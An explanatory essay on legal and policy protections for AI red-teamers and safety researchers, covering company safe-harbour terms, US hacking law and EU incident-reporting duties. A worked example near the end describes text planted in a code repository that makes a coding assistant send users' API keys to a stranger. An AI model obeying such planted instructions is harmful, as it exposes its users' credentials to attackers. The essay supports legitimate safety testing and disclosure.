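Suppose a university researcher tests whether a chatbot that refuses to give self-harm advice in English also refuses in Zulu. She pays for an ordinary account, sends 200 translated questions, and plans to report the results to the company before publishing them. She harms nobody and sees nobody else's data. But usage policies generally forbid asking for such content, and the company's monitoring software records only that her account has asked for self-harm advice 200 times. The company may close the account, which she also needs for her other work.

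In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that the terms of several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, prohibited much of this research. They knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, repeatedly lost access to Midjourney after he found that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

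The paper doesn't establish how common suspensions are. Much of its evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, which leave out anyone the terms had already deterred. The authors also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

A lawsuit is less likely than a suspension but could cost far more. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets them sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works.

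It is unclear how either law applies to a prompt typed into a chat box. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Under this ruling, the Zulu questions probably don't violate the CFAA, while opening a stranger's chat might.

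When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI claimed that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. OpenAI made the claim in its own defense, so it is weak evidence that the company would sue a safety researcher, but a cautious university lawyer would notice it.

Researchers have sought an exemption from Section 1201 of US copyright law for research on AI safety and trustworthiness. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre supported the exemption in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), as did the Justice Department's computer crime section. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, mainly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from Section 1201.

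### Material that is illegal to possess

No company can give permission to break criminal law. In many countries, possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime even for research, and the ban can extend to AI-generated images. A researcher who suspects that an image generator will produce such material therefore can't safely check by asking for it.

The usual advice to save evidence and attach it to a report also becomes dangerous. Even if such an image appears by accident, saving it may count as possession and attaching it may count as distribution. The safer course is to stop, make no copies, and describe the product, version and time in words to a specialised body, such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

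In the FLARE-AI survey, Longpre and colleagues found guidance on child sexual abuse material in only one of 12 reporting systems, the AI Incident Database. The 2024 safe-harbour paper recommends that governments issue guidelines and, where appropriate, protect responsible testing by law. In November 2025, the UK government announced that it would let authorised testers check whether AI models can produce this material. The change would help child-safety organisations and developers, but not independent researchers without authorisation.

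### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

OpenAI's wording is the most useful of the three for research on models. A November 2025 copy of its bounty rules offers safe harbour for "model issues research", even though jailbreaks earn no reward. OpenAI also states that this policy takes precedence over any conflicting agreement, which should include the usage policy that the Zulu questions break. But monitoring software can still close the researcher's account before anyone considers which document applies.

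Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it reserves the "sole determination" of who has done so. It generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its guidelines, one of which requires them to comply with all applicable laws. That is awkward for researchers who want protection precisely because they aren't sure whether an anti-hacking law covers their tests. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating that it authorises research under the policy.

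Anthropic's promise of legal protection covers research "in accordance with this Policy", and the policy leaves jailbreaks out of scope. The promise therefore probably doesn't protect someone who finds a jailbreak and emails it to Anthropic, even though the company asks people to do so.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, by contrast, has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, according to Google's 2024 account of its AI bounty. The Zulu questions could qualify as scientific. Google also wrote "we buy bugs, not silence" and said it would continue to work with researchers in good faith, but neither statement is a promise not to sue.

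| | OpenAI, bounty rules | Anthropic, bounty policy | Google, 2024 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express promise of safe harbour | Yes | Yes, with good faith judged by Anthropic alone | No |
| Testing what a model writes | Covered if it follows the rules | Out of scope | Possible under the scientific exception |
| Protection against account suspension | Not in its rules of engagement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

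GitHub makes specific legal promises to researchers. It treats research that follows its policy as authorised under the CFAA and similar laws, waives DMCA claims, and grants a limited exemption from its other site policies. It also promises not to notify the police about accidental or good-faith violations.

Even GitHub's promise can't cover another company's systems. Anthropic's website policy excludes systems that a third party runs, even if they are under an Anthropic domain. OpenAI's payment to Hacktron would not have stopped the maker of the forum software from suing. A researcher testing whether an assistant leaks data through a connected calendar may therefore need permission from both the assistant's developer and the calendar company.

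### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbours

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. Both would cover any behaviour the usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. The company would also no longer have the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith.

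The proposal suggested two ways to run the technical part. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and give them API keys that the company could trace to the approving organisation. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans, and the company would check a flagged account against the register before suspending it. If it still suspended the account, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in about 30 days.

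Longpre and colleagues argue that bad actors could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what they did, judged afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure policy would lose it. Klyman and colleagues add that foreign adversaries will look for flaws anyway, so banning honest testing mainly keeps the public from learning about the flaws.

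This reply works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence months later and a criminal gains little from a promise that excludes crimes. It works less well for account suspensions, because the company has to decide whether to leave an account open while the person is still using it. Someone collecting instructions for a poison may have them all before the review ends. Klyman and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks".

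Reviewing claims would also take a lot of work. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to honest researchers. If every researcher and 5% of the other account holders claim to be doing research, the company receives 595 claims, of which only 17% are honest. At an hour per claim, the review takes 595 hours. Requiring researchers to register in advance would remove most of the false claims, but it would also exclude people who discover a flaw by accident or have no institution to vouch for them.

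*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) attributes companies' restrictions to a fear of exposing flaws in their products. Some companies may well have that motive, but they also need to stop real misuse, and the same monitoring catches both researchers and people misusing the product. The 2024 paper is more careful, acknowledging that its proposal needs a fuller answer to its critics and more evidence on the trade-offs.

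### What companies and platforms have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. Cohere already allowed adversarial testing if researchers reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Three months later, Klyman and colleagues reported that several companies had said they wouldn't change their policies until a government made them.

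HackerOne has since written standard wording that any of its customers can choose to adopt. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the wording also covers people who study safety and other unexpected behaviour. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support the researcher if someone else sues over authorised research, but the protection covers only systems that the company owns or controls (HackerOne, 2026).

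Under HackerOne's guidance, as in the 2024 proposal, a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to established practice, and the company shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne, but its policy reserves the decision about good faith for Anthropic.

HackerOne enables its older safe harbour, for conventional security research, by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can display the AI safe-harbour badge while its rules still exclude jailbreaks. A researcher would then have to ask whether the safe harbour protects her jailbreak tests.

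Some privacy laws require companies to report unauthorised access to personal data, and it isn't always clear whether a researcher's test counts. HackerOne suggests that a clear statement of authorisation may help companies distinguish such a test from a reportable breach.

### The US Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It defined good-faith research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to promote security or safety. This definition excludes a researcher who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet.

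The policy also says the department will not prosecute most cases that rest solely on exceeding contractual authorisation, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). This could protect researchers who ask the Zulu questions, which the good-faith rule might not cover because self-harm advice may not count as a "security flaw".

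Krebs on Security points out that defendants can't use the policy as a defence in court and that it doesn't stop civil suits. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries, and the department can change it without Congress's approval.

The US Justice Department has archived its 2022 announcement of the policy, with a warning that the information may be outdated. Departments routinely archive old press releases, so this doesn't show that the policy has ended. Researchers should check the policy in the current Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors, before they rely on it.

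*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills on advanced AI and finds that they regulate developers but include no safe harbour for researchers who use AI tools. Michigan's bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A developer could respond by blocking more security work, including legitimate research, because its filters can't easily distinguish that research from attacks.

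### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Article 14 requires manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A researcher who attacks her own test account doesn't trigger the reporting duty, but her report can if it contains evidence that somebody else has used the flaw against a victim.

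The manufacturer reports through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which also passes the report to a national response team. There are three deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Notification with general details of the flaw and any remedy | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available |

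The same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, and a final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and explain what they can do to protect themselves. For example, if attackers exploited a flaw in a coding tool that some customers hadn't updated, the company would have to tell those customers.

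These reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. Most of the regulation, including its fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. Many of the 96 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues found without a reporting channel will have to create one if they sell software products in the EU.

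The regulation covers only some hosted AI services. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. It does cover installed products, such as a phone app or Claude Code, and any of the manufacturer's remote services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. This seems to include the servers that run the model behind a company's own app. A flaw in those servers could therefore be reportable because the company offers an app, even if the attacker used the website. Hosted services outside the regulation may still have to report under other EU laws, such as the NIS2 directive on network security.

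### The AI Act and its code of practice

The reporting duty in the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, depends more on harm than on exploited flaws. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure.

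According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty applies whether people reach the model through a website, an app or another company's product. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since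 2 August 2026.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, agree to send a first report within two days of learning about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A jailbreak report triggers a deadline only if it shows that such harm has occurred.

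The code also contains something close to the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wanted. Signatories agree to give enough independent external evaluators free access to their models, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators must meet conditions such as protecting user data and following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings.

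This is stronger than any of the promises in the companies' own policies, because it covers accounts as well as lawsuits and limits how long a company can demand silence. But it protects evaluators working under the code's access arrangements, whom the companies select using criteria they publish. It probably doesn't cover someone unknown to the company who uses a paid account to send a model 200 questions in Zulu.

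### One exploited flaw, hour by hour

Suppose a company sells customers in the EU a coding assistant that they install on their computers. On Friday at 18:00, a researcher reports that text planted in a code repository makes the assistant send the user's API keys to a stranger. She attaches a log showing someone using a customer's stolen key.

| Time | Hours since the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
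| Friday 18:00 | 0 | The report arrives |
| Friday 19:00 | 1 | An analyst matches the log to the company's own records, so it now has reliable evidence of an attack |
| Friday 22:00 | 4 | Ten attempts to reproduce the flaw all fail |
| Saturday 00:00 | 6 | Engineers block the address that received the keys and start warning customers to replace theirs |
| Saturday 19:00 | 25 | The early warning is due |
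| Monday 19:00 | 73 | The fuller notification is due |

The failed attempts don't remove the duty to report. An analyst would normally set such a report aside until more detail arrived, but here the log already shows that someone has exploited the flaw. The analyst must therefore look for evidence of an attack before trying to reproduce anything.

The early warning takes little work because it doesn't have to explain the cause or include a fix. By Monday evening, the company must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any steps that it or its users can take. The engineers who know these details are also making the repair. They may spend the weekend looking for a better remedy than blocking one address, since the attacker can use another.

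Other laws may set deadlines for the same event. If the attacker accessed personal data, the EU's data protection law generally gives the company 72 hours to notify a regulator. If the company also provides a model with systemic risk and has signed the code, it must decide whether this was a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. If it was, the company's first report is due by Wednesday evening.

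Suppose nobody works at the weekend. A company that aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, could reply on Wednesday and still be on time. If its legal deadlines ran from the moment the report arrived, it would have missed two of them by then. The company could argue that it became aware only when someone read the report. A regulator might accept that argument for a single weekend, but probably not for a backlog in which reports go unread for months.

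A company that closes reports quickly could also miss evidence that triggers its duty to report. If an earlier report described the same flaw but contained no evidence of an attack, an analyst or one of HackerOne's AI agents could correctly close the new report as a duplicate and overlook an attack log included with it. Companies could avoid this by asking on the submission form whether anyone has used the flaw against a real victim, and having a person read every report marked yes. People who send automated reports will soon learn to answer yes, so the form should also ask for the evidence.
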